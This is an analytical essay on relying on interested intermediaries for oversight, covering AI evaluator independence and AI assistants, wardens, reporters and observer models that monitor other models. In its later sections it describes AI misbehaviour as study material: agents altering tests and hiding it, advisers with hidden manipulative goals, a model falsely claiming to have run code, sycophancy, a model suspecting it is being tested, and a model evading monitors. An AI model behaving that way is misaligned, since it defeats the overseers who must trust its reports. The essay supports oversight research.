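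In a simple version of their model, an incident's severity, *s*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The intermediary knows *s* and the overseer doesn't. The overseer chooses a response, *r*, from 0 (do nothing) to 1 (shut the system down). The overseer wants the response to match the severity, and the intermediary wants it to be 0.1 lower. Their losses are

overseer: (*r* − *s*)²

intermediary: (*r* − *s* + 0.1)²

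Both sides know all of this, and the overseer can't check what the intermediary reports.

If the overseer believed exact figures, the intermediary would report an incident of 0.6 as 0.5. If the overseer then added 0.1 to every report, the intermediary would say 0.4. The intermediary would offset any other correction in the same way, so the overseer can't trust exact figures.

A cruder report can be. Suppose the intermediary says "minor" for anything below 0.7 and "serious" for anything above it. The overseer responds to each word with the average severity it covers, which is 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "serious". An intermediary that sees an incident of exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. For milder incidents it prefers "minor", and for worse ones it prefers "serious". It therefore has no reason to depart from the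 rule. The cutoff, *a*, comes from the equation

*a* − 0.1 = ½ (*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2),

which gives *a* = 0.7.

This is the most informative report possible with a gap of 0.1, because a third category would require a gap below about 0.083. For a larger gap, *g*, the cutoff is ½ + 2*g*. At a gap of 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1, so "minor" covers the whole scale and the report conveys nothing.

Fischer and Stocken (2001) found in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication* that a better-informed adviser with its own interests may pass on less information. Suppose, in the same model, that the intermediary can tell only which quarter of the scale an incident falls in. For an incident in the second quarter, it wants a response of 0.275. An honest report produces 0.375, and a false report of "first quarter" produces 0.125, which is further from what it wants, so it tells the truth. A fully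 informed intermediary asked to name a quarter would instead report the quarter below whenever an incident was just above a boundary.

| What the overseer relies on | Overseer's average loss |
| --- | --- |
| No report | 0.083 |
| "Minor" or "serious" from a fully informed intermediary | 0.031 |
| The fully informed intermediary's own decision | 0.009 |
| An honest report of the quarter | 0.005 |

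The overseer does better by letting the intermediary decide than by asking for its advice, as long as the two want fairly similar responses (Dessein 2002, *Authority and Communication in Organizations*). If the intermediary wanted a response lower by a third of the scale, the overseer would do better to decide without any report. Handing over the decision also means giving up oversight, which a regulator may have no right to do.

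The overseer's distrust hurts the intermediary too. The intermediary's average loss is 0.041 with the two-word report, but would be 0.010 if it could bind itself to report exact figures honestly. A company that wants people to believe its safety claims therefore has a selfish reason to invite an evaluator it can't control.

### A second interested party in the chain

In AI evaluation, a company often knows the most about its model, an evaluator learns some of this from the company, and a regulator or the public hears from the evaluator. *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models such chains. If everyone follows a fixed rule for what to say, adding another intermediary with its own interests never increases the information that gets through, and can reduce it if that intermediary's bias is stronger than the others'.

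It can help if the intermediary sometimes acts at random. *Communication via a Strategic Mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) showed that an intermediary with the right kind of interests of its own can do as much good as the best neutral one. Suppose the company wants a response 0.25 lower than the overseer does, so a direct report would convey nothing. The evaluator is inclined to be harsh and wants a response 0.15 higher than the overseer does.

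The company calls incidents below 0.8 "minor" and the rest "serious". The evaluator passes on every "serious" report and changes one in six "minor" reports, chosen at random, to "serious". The overseer knows this and responds with 0.4 to "minor" and only 0.7 to "serious", since some of the serious reports are false alarms. A company with an incident of 0.9 wants a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.7 than to 0.4, so it is now better off admitting that the incident is serious. The evaluator is willing to choose at random because the response it wants when it hears "minor" is 0.55, exactly halfway between 0.4 and 0.7. The overseer's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.063.

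The reasoning behind the example is more useful than its exact numbers. If an overseer expects some false alarms and so reacts less harshly to each alarm, a company has less to fear from admitting a problem. An evaluator who leans towards the company can't help in this way. The numbers are unrealistic because no real evaluator would deliberately change one report in six, and nobody knows the parties' preferences to two decimal places. The model also assumes that the evaluator has only the company's word, but an evaluator with access to the AI models and records can check them directly.

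### The dragomans of Istanbul

For centuries, European embassies in Istanbul depended on intermediaries whose interests they had reason to distrust. Few diplomats knew Turkish, so they dealt with the Ottoman court through dragomans, who interpreted, carried messages, gathered news and often negotiated. Many dragomans were Ottoman subjects from a small number of Catholic families in the city. *The Dragoman Renaissance* (Rothman, 2021) describes how these families intermarried and worked for several embassies, including rival ones.

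A dragoman, or interpreter, who delivered an ambassador's threat in full could suffer for it. In 1649, during a war with Venice, the Ottoman authorities executed the Venetian embassy's dragoman, Giovanni Antonio Grillo. Dragomans softened messages in both directions, often to protect themselves. Lewis (2004) notes in *From Babel to Dragomans* that the sultans addressed European monarchs as loyal inferiors in their letters, while the translations used the language of friendship. Each side could believe that the other had addressed it properly.

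The embassies tried to train their own interpreters. Venice began sending young men to its Istanbul embassy to learn Turkish in 1551, France set up a similar scheme in 1669, and Austria opened an academy in Vienna in 1754. The Venetian scheme had mixed results, as some students never learned the language well and sons of the established dragoman families took many of the places. Training could teach a loyal subject the language, but it could not provide a dragoman's long acquaintance with Ottoman officials, which made him useful and also gave him a reason not to offend the court.

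The evidence that dragomans were disloyal is weaker than the evidence that hospital interpreters make errors. Much of it comes from the complaints of ambassadors, who had their own reasons to blame a dragoman when negotiations failed.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of an intermediary's interests much more directly. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

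Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They moved 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system for two years, in which they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

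Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, whereas honest errors would have fallen on both sides of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

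Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so when it no longer risked losing them clients. The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the reductions were largest at the worst polluters.

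The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements. The regulator could also impose heavy penalties on plants over the limit, so an accurate reading gave those plants a reason to act.

### Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

AI companies' relationship with their evaluators resembles the old system in Gujarat in some respects. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Individual Transluce employees also need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but an evaluator who wants to be approved may also avoid becoming known as a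 harsh critic.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include not depending on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. Pooled funding was part of the system that worked in Gujarat.

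Other evaluators don't take fees. Transluce accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR relies on donations, and AI companies give it free use of their models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that donors and former employees still connect many evaluators with the industry. But much of the money comes from charities that worry AI could cause a catastrophe, and they might prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. This makes the donors' influence harder to predict than the influence of a plant that pays its auditor.

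The evaluators have written a standard for their own independence, called AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it:

- The checklist asks whether an evaluator works for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not about past jobs or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No".
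- The standard forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid its competitors from doing so. Goodfire, which is to assess OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025.

These are gaps in the rules, and neither case is evidence of a biased report. METR disclosed the job discussions itself, and Anthropic's investment doesn't show that it has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire's interests are also hard to guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, but also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

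Access may influence an evaluator more than money does. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company to give it access, and it might not be invited back after a harsh report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's position is rather like the dragomans', because the closeness that helps it understand the company could also make it reluctant to offend.

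METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether models had crossed the early warning threshold, which is evidence against the idea that it simply reports what Anthropic wants. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so the disagreement didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. A finding that would delay a valuable product would be a much harder test of both organisations.

Government evaluators would not depend on a company's invitation in the same way, but their superiors have interests of their own. For example, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

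### Vetoes, redactions and delays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Yet in private negotiations, both companies sought strict control over publication until at least October 5, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

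The terms that followed differ between the companies, and also between evaluators at the same company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six METR employees working in its offices. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and sign off reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, while they learn how its models work. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, also reports OpenAI's reply that it doesn't seek to approve whole reports and usually removes only confidential details.

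| Evaluator | Access | Company's control over the public report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Redactions, but no veto |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Negotiated with each evaluator | Review and approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

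OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay may give the company time to fix a security flaw before attackers learn about it. But a report due next month, however complete, cannot help a regulator decide whether to allow a model's release next week.

Mowshowitz quotes an unusual restriction in the terms for Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps office gossip from reaching the public, but it could also keep out a worried engineer's account, which may not be documented anywhere. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

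A company can influence a report without having the right to change it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had acted without permission against the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They also said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. OpenAI's comments may well have improved the report, but readers who have only the final version can't tell whether the comments also softened it.

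### Trade secrets and suspicious gaps

The companies have serious reasons for these limits. Besides the danger of helping malicious actors, they worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports two proposals for preventing this. Company employees could watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators could be barred from working at more than one company at a time. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator with only one company to work for has more to lose by offending it.

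Anthropic told METR that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative partly because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a commercial concern, but it could also be a safety concern if faster development elsewhere would be dangerous. An outsider can't tell which concern mattered more.

Critics reply that evaluators often need the secrets to judge risk, and a person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that such evidence can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Others object that the access falls short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz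 welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but also regards the pilot as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Legitimate reasons for secrecy make a company's silence harder to interpret. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a seller who can stay silent about a product but can't lie. Sensible buyers assume the worst about silence, so a seller whose news is slightly better than the worst reveals it. That makes the remaining silent sellers look worse still, and the process continues until almost everyone has revealed what they know. Trade secrets interrupt this process because a company may have an innocent reason to stay silent. A reader who assumes the worst about every redaction will misjudge companies that are protecting real secrets, but will be easy to mislead if they assume the best.

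Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty if they are allowed to say what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. METR used a similar right in its assessment of Anthropic and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot METR ran with four companies, stated that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

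Readers can learn from such statements how much evidence is missing, but they still can't check the evaluator's reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Readers can rely only on METR's judgement where the evidence is missing, so METR's own interests matter more.

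Even a restricted evaluator can correct a company's account. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

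The public wording accurately described the central estimate, and nothing suggests that Anthropic invented the figure, as some of the Gujarat auditors seem to have done. But the wording left out the company's own doubt about whether the true figure was above or below 2. The public could learn of that doubt because an outsider had read both versions.

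## A single AI assistant as the intermediary

Neither the six METR employees at Anthropic nor Anthropic's own staff can read everything the company's models produce. Many proposals for overseeing AI therefore give a person one AI assistant, which goes through a model's original output and helps the person judge it. The assistant may be a different model from the one under review, a second copy of that model, or the same model answering questions about its own work.

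### Consultants, critics and reporters

In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for one answer before a less informed judge. A typical experiment uses a question with two possible answers about a long story that only the adviser can read. The judge questions the adviser and then picks an answer. Researchers often tell the adviser which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half the time, to imitate an expert whose aims differ from the judge's. A judge who always followed this adviser would do no better than someone tossing a coin. The judge can improve on that only if wrong answers are harder to defend, for example because the adviser must support its case with quotations that a program checks against the story. (Debate adds a second adviser, which defends the other answer.)

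A critic looking for flaws in the refund code might report that the agent changed the refund-limit test's expected answer after the test failed, and give the line number. The manager can look at that line without understanding the rest of the code. A report of no flaws is harder to use, because the code may be sound or the critic may have missed a problem.

The manager might ask a trained reporter whether the agent had recognised that its new code could overpay customers. If the transcript doesn't contain the answer, the manager can't check the reporter's reply against it and has to trust how the developers trained the reporter.

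Experiments from 2022 to 2024 showed that such assistants can help people evaluate AI output but can also mislead them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques, but the models also seemed to recognise some flaws that they left out. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), non-experts using an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot alone or unaided people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), a model trained as a critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone, but caught no more real ones. *Language Models Learn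 to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training models to win human approval did not make their answers more accurate, but people with only a few minutes to check the answers accepted wrong ones more often, by 24% in question answering and 18% in programming.

### What a model has in place of interests

Training can bias a model much as a fee, or the hope of a job at the company being reported on, can bias a human intermediary. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. This rewards whatever people approve of when they read an answer, which may differ from what they would approve of if they knew all the facts.

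Suppose the engineering manager rates a summarising model's reports from 0 to 5. A report that everything went well gets 5, or 0 if the manager discovers that it is false. A report that mentions the two altered tests gets 3. If the manager discovers one false report in ten, hiding the altered tests earns 4.5 on average. Training on these ratings therefore pushes the model towards hiding altered tests, even though the manager never wanted that and even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

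This bias is less predictable than that of the Gujarat auditors, who tended to report low pollution readings. A model that learned to seek approval may understate incidents to a manager eager to release the software and exaggerate them to a safety team that praises every warning. An overseer who asks, "This is safe to release, isn't it?" can cause the distortion.

Models also tend to favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this preference was. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models that tend to make the same mistakes as they do. In the practice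 roon described at OpenAI, a second copy of Astra reads what the first has written, so whatever led the first copy into a mistake may also lead the second to accept it.

### Which forms of help cause over-reliance

An assistant without such bias can still mislead people who trust it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, in which case the human judge would add nothing.

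Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an assistant's output have this effect. The task was to decide whether one sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini model was accurate. An AI fact-checker divided each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that reached it as a measure of confidence.

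Over 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual participants, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided participants was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

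The researchers then showed different groups of participants different parts of the fact-checker's output. They counted participants as over-relying on it if they did worse than participants without help on the sentences it had got wrong. This happened when participants saw the verdict together with either the reasoning or the confidence score. Participants who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% without help. However, their accuracy fell so much when it was wrong that their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

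Participants who saw only the search results and quotations did better overall. They were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided participants. No other form of help significantly improved overall accuracy. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, so the fact-checker's choice of what to quote seems to have helped. When the researchers combined the fact-checker's more confident verdicts with majority votes from people who saw the search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

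The quotations were verbatim extracts from web pages, so participants saw part of the original text, selected by the fact-checker for relevance. The verdict let them adopt the fact-checker's conclusion instead of reaching their own. An overseer of the refund code could similarly ask an assistant for the lines that changed in the test file, without its opinion on whether to release. But this fact-checker had no reason to mislead anyone. Jain and colleagues did not test a biased assistant, which could choose accurate quotations that all supported a false conclusion.

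The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time over the full set. The quotations no longer helped significantly with the difficult sentences, and the complete output, with verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than working unaided. This is probably because the fact-checker hadn't improved, so people who deferred to it now gave up better judgements of their own. A company that tests an assistant on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have some experience.

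### A model that warns people about another model

An assistant can also watch a person's conversation with another AI model and warn the person if something seems wrong. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) call this assistant a warden in *LLM Wardens*. Their 120 participants each made four decisions with help from an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which of three funds to invest in, whether to back a bold or a safe business plan, and which files to let a coding agent open. In two of the four tasks, the adviser was much like a consultant defending a wrong answer, because it had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a fund with a high broker's fee.

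Some participants also had a warden, which read the conversation but not the adviser's private reasoning. It could send notes that only the participant saw, but it could not block anything. For example, when a coding agent requested access to a participant's entire home directory, the warden explained that a website project didn't need it. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

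Manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced their success rate most in the investment task, by 45 percentage points. In the hiring task the reduction was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision less often, by 8.6 points on average. In one case, the warden objected to a "leading question" from an honest broker recommending the best fund. Some false alarms did little harm, because participants who hesitated to give an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered the specific files it needed.

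Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Let *m* be the share of advisers that are manipulative, and suppose every bad decision costs the same. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with manipulative advisers and causes 8.6 per 100 with honest ones, so it does more good than harm if

35*m* > 8.6(1 − *m*),

which means that *m* must be above about 20%. If giving in to a manipulative adviser costs ten times as much as needlessly rejecting an honest one's advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden with this many false alarms makes sense for guarding access to private files, but probably not for everyday shopping advice.

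Wachowiak and colleagues also ran over 16,000 simulated conversations, in which AI models took the participants' place. Manipulative advisers succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. A weak warden therefore provided most of the protection that a strong one did. In a separate comparison, the adviser's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a fixed alert.

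Explanations may lead people to follow an assistant more closely, whether it is right or wrong. That would explain both this result and the fact-checking experiment, where explanations encouraged people to trust wrong verdicts. The simulated participants followed the warden more closely than people did, so explanations may matter less to a human reader. The experiments also did not include an adviser trained to avoid a warden's suspicion, or a warden with a hidden goal of its own.

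### Eliciting latent knowledge

A warden can warn only about what appears in the conversation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider what to do when the important information is inside the model. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computations but doesn't put into its output. To elicit it, developers need a reporter that gives people this information even when they can't check the answer.

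The main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. To predict well, the model presumably has to keep track of the diamond itself. The developers attach a reporter, which reads the model's internal activity and answers the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

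This training could produce a direct translator, which puts the model's own information about the diamond into words. It could also produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the cameras would believe.

| What happened | What the cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touched the diamond | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
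| A thief took it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | What looks like the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If people can recognise only the simple cases, the training questions will all resemble the first two rows. With 1,000 such questions, both reporters score 1,000, and the developers can't tell from the score which one they have. If in ten of the 1,000 cases a photograph fools the people who supply the answers, the human simulator gives the same wrong answers and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. Training would then favour the human simulator, which tells the overseer only what they could learn by watching the cameras.

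Training might find the direct translator anyway. The model has already worked out where the diamond is, so reading that off might be simpler than simulating a person's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring simple or fast reporters for reasons like this, but they worried that an advanced model might represent the world in terms so unlike human ones that translating them would be harder than imitating a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and for each of their proposals they could describe a situation in which it failed. Whether the proposals would also fail on the models that companies actually build is a question for experiments.

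### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

The simplest reporter is the model itself, and Anthropic already uses Claude this way to look for misuse by customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's software asks Claude for a short assessment of the conversation after each reply. Claude states whether the user's request may be harmful, how urgently a person should review it and why. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest.

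The stronger classifier may have missed some misuse too, so these percentages don't show what share of all misuse Claude caught. Zhang and colleagues do report that the method exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Reporting misuse is also easier than reporting on oneself, because the suspect is usually the user, and models are less reliable when asked about their own misconduct.

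*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B, a model with public weights, to play a second role called the observer, which reports on the model's usual role as an assistant. Both roles use the same weights (the numbers that determine what a model computes), so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's answer as well as the text. The assistant doesn't see questions to the observer, so they don't influence what it does next.

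The first stage of training used about 45,000 questions of two kinds. In the first kind, the observer had to predict a feature of the assistant's answer. To establish the correct responses, the researchers sampled five answers from the assistant and had another model write questions about them. In the second kind, the researchers gave the assistant an instruction that the observer could not see, such as to talk like a pirate, and asked the observer to explain the resulting behaviour.

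In the second stage, the observer learned to reason before responding. In one exercise, it estimated how likely the assistant was to behave in a certain way if the prompt were different. The penalty was (*p* − *q*)², where *p* was the observer's estimate and *q* was the share of samples in which the assistant behaved that way. An estimate of 60% when the share was 80% would give a penalty of 0.04. Further training in both stages kept the assistant's own behaviour close to what it had been.

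This design avoids part of the problem that Christiano and colleagues described. The researchers took the correct answers from what the assistant did when they ran it, so an observer that repeated what people would believe would lose points whenever people were wrong. But the method works only for questions that researchers can settle by running the assistant again. For example, they could find out whether the assistant would have given another user a different answer, but not whether a diamond is still in a vault.

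The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that its training had not covered, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tests. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
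| --- | --- |
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same kind of training without a separate observer role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A larger outside model, GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A separate model reading the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two outside models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

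In one transcript, the assistant claimed to have run code when it had not, and maintained the claim when the user asked about it. The observer reported that the claim was false. However, GLM-5.3 was just as good at finding lies of this sort from the transcript alone. It scored 0.995 on tests made up of false claims to have run code and false claims to be human.

The observer had a bigger advantage when the text contained no clues. One user asked whether it was wrong not to tip when collecting food from a restaurant, and said they thought it was. The assistant agreed. Without the user's opinion, it had given the opposite answer in 14 of 15 samples. A person reading the conversation would see only a plausible answer, but the observer was much better than the other methods at telling when the user's opinion had changed the assistant's answer. It also predicted well how irrelevant considerations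 would shift the assistant's estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Typically, the researchers told the assistant that a high estimate would trigger a donation to a bad cause.

The researchers attribute part of this success to the shared weights, because the two outside models did far worse with the same training data. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Both outside models also did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no special training, and worse than Qwen itself, which scored 0.793 when it read the transcript as an outsider. They may have been poor monitors already, or the training may have harmed them. Even if sharing weights does help, the observer may have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour without reading anything that resembles a belief or intention, as the researchers acknowledge.

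The observer's best score came from yes-or-no questions that it answered immediately. When it reasoned before stating a probability, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's. The researchers did not check the accuracy of its longer explanations, which are what an overseer would read. An overseer could therefore use the scores it gives transcripts to choose which ones to examine, but would have less reason to trust its account of what happened in them.

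A method with a good AUROC can still miss many cases if bad behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a lie, and that the suspicion scores of honest and dishonest transcripts follow bell curves of equal width. If the company tolerates false alarms on 1% of honest transcripts, the observer, with an AUROC of 0.907, finds about 32 of the lies, misses about 68, and raises 99 false alarms. Asking the assistant directly, with an AUROC of 0.776, finds about 10 lies at the same false alarm rate.

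The study covered one fairly small model, and the test for cheating at programming had only 40 items. None of the models had been deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. The assistant also wrote its answers without a chain of thought, so the study can't show whether the observer would beat a monitor that reads one.

Sharing weights also has a drawback, because training one role affects the other. Training the observer raised the assistant's AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892 when the researchers asked the assistant directly about its behaviour. That change was welcome, but training that made the assistant deceptive might make the observer deceptive as well. The researchers also advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

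### Turning internal activity into text

Other tools read the model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal activity, from outside. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The one in the observer study scored 0.796 on the oversight tests, but it was better than the observer at predicting details of the assistant's next answer, such as its opening words (71% accuracy compared with 63%). The researchers cite other work showing that such tools can confabulate, giving fluent answers that the activations don't support.

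*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a different tool, trained at Anthropic without any correct answers. One model, *V*, turns a list of activations, *h*, into a description in English. Another model, *R*, receives only the description and estimates the original numbers from it. Training adjusts both models to make the difference between *h* and *R*(*V*(*h*)) as small as possible. Translators use a similar check when they translate a text back into its original language and compare the two versions.

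A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activations, but not that the description is true in its ordinary sense. Suppose *V* wrote "the user mentions rain" whenever the model suspected that it was being tested, and *R* learned what the phrase stood for. *R* could then reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the description would mislead an overseer. Both models start as copies of the model under study, so they tend somewhat to use words in their normal sense, but the training doesn't explicitly reward this.

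Researchers therefore need to check the descriptions against something else. For example, they can look for facts they already know. The tool's descriptions mentioned traits that the conversation implied, such as a user's gender or occupation. The descriptions are therefore informative, but this is weak evidence that the tool reads the model's thoughts, because a tool that guessed from the subject of the conversation might mention the same traits. Such a tool would be like a human simulator that had seen only part of the camera footage.

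A stricter check is to change the prompt. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. If that is right, removing signs of a test from the prompt should change the descriptions, and perhaps Claude's behaviour too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case-study findings by varying the prompt and by using other methods of reading activations.

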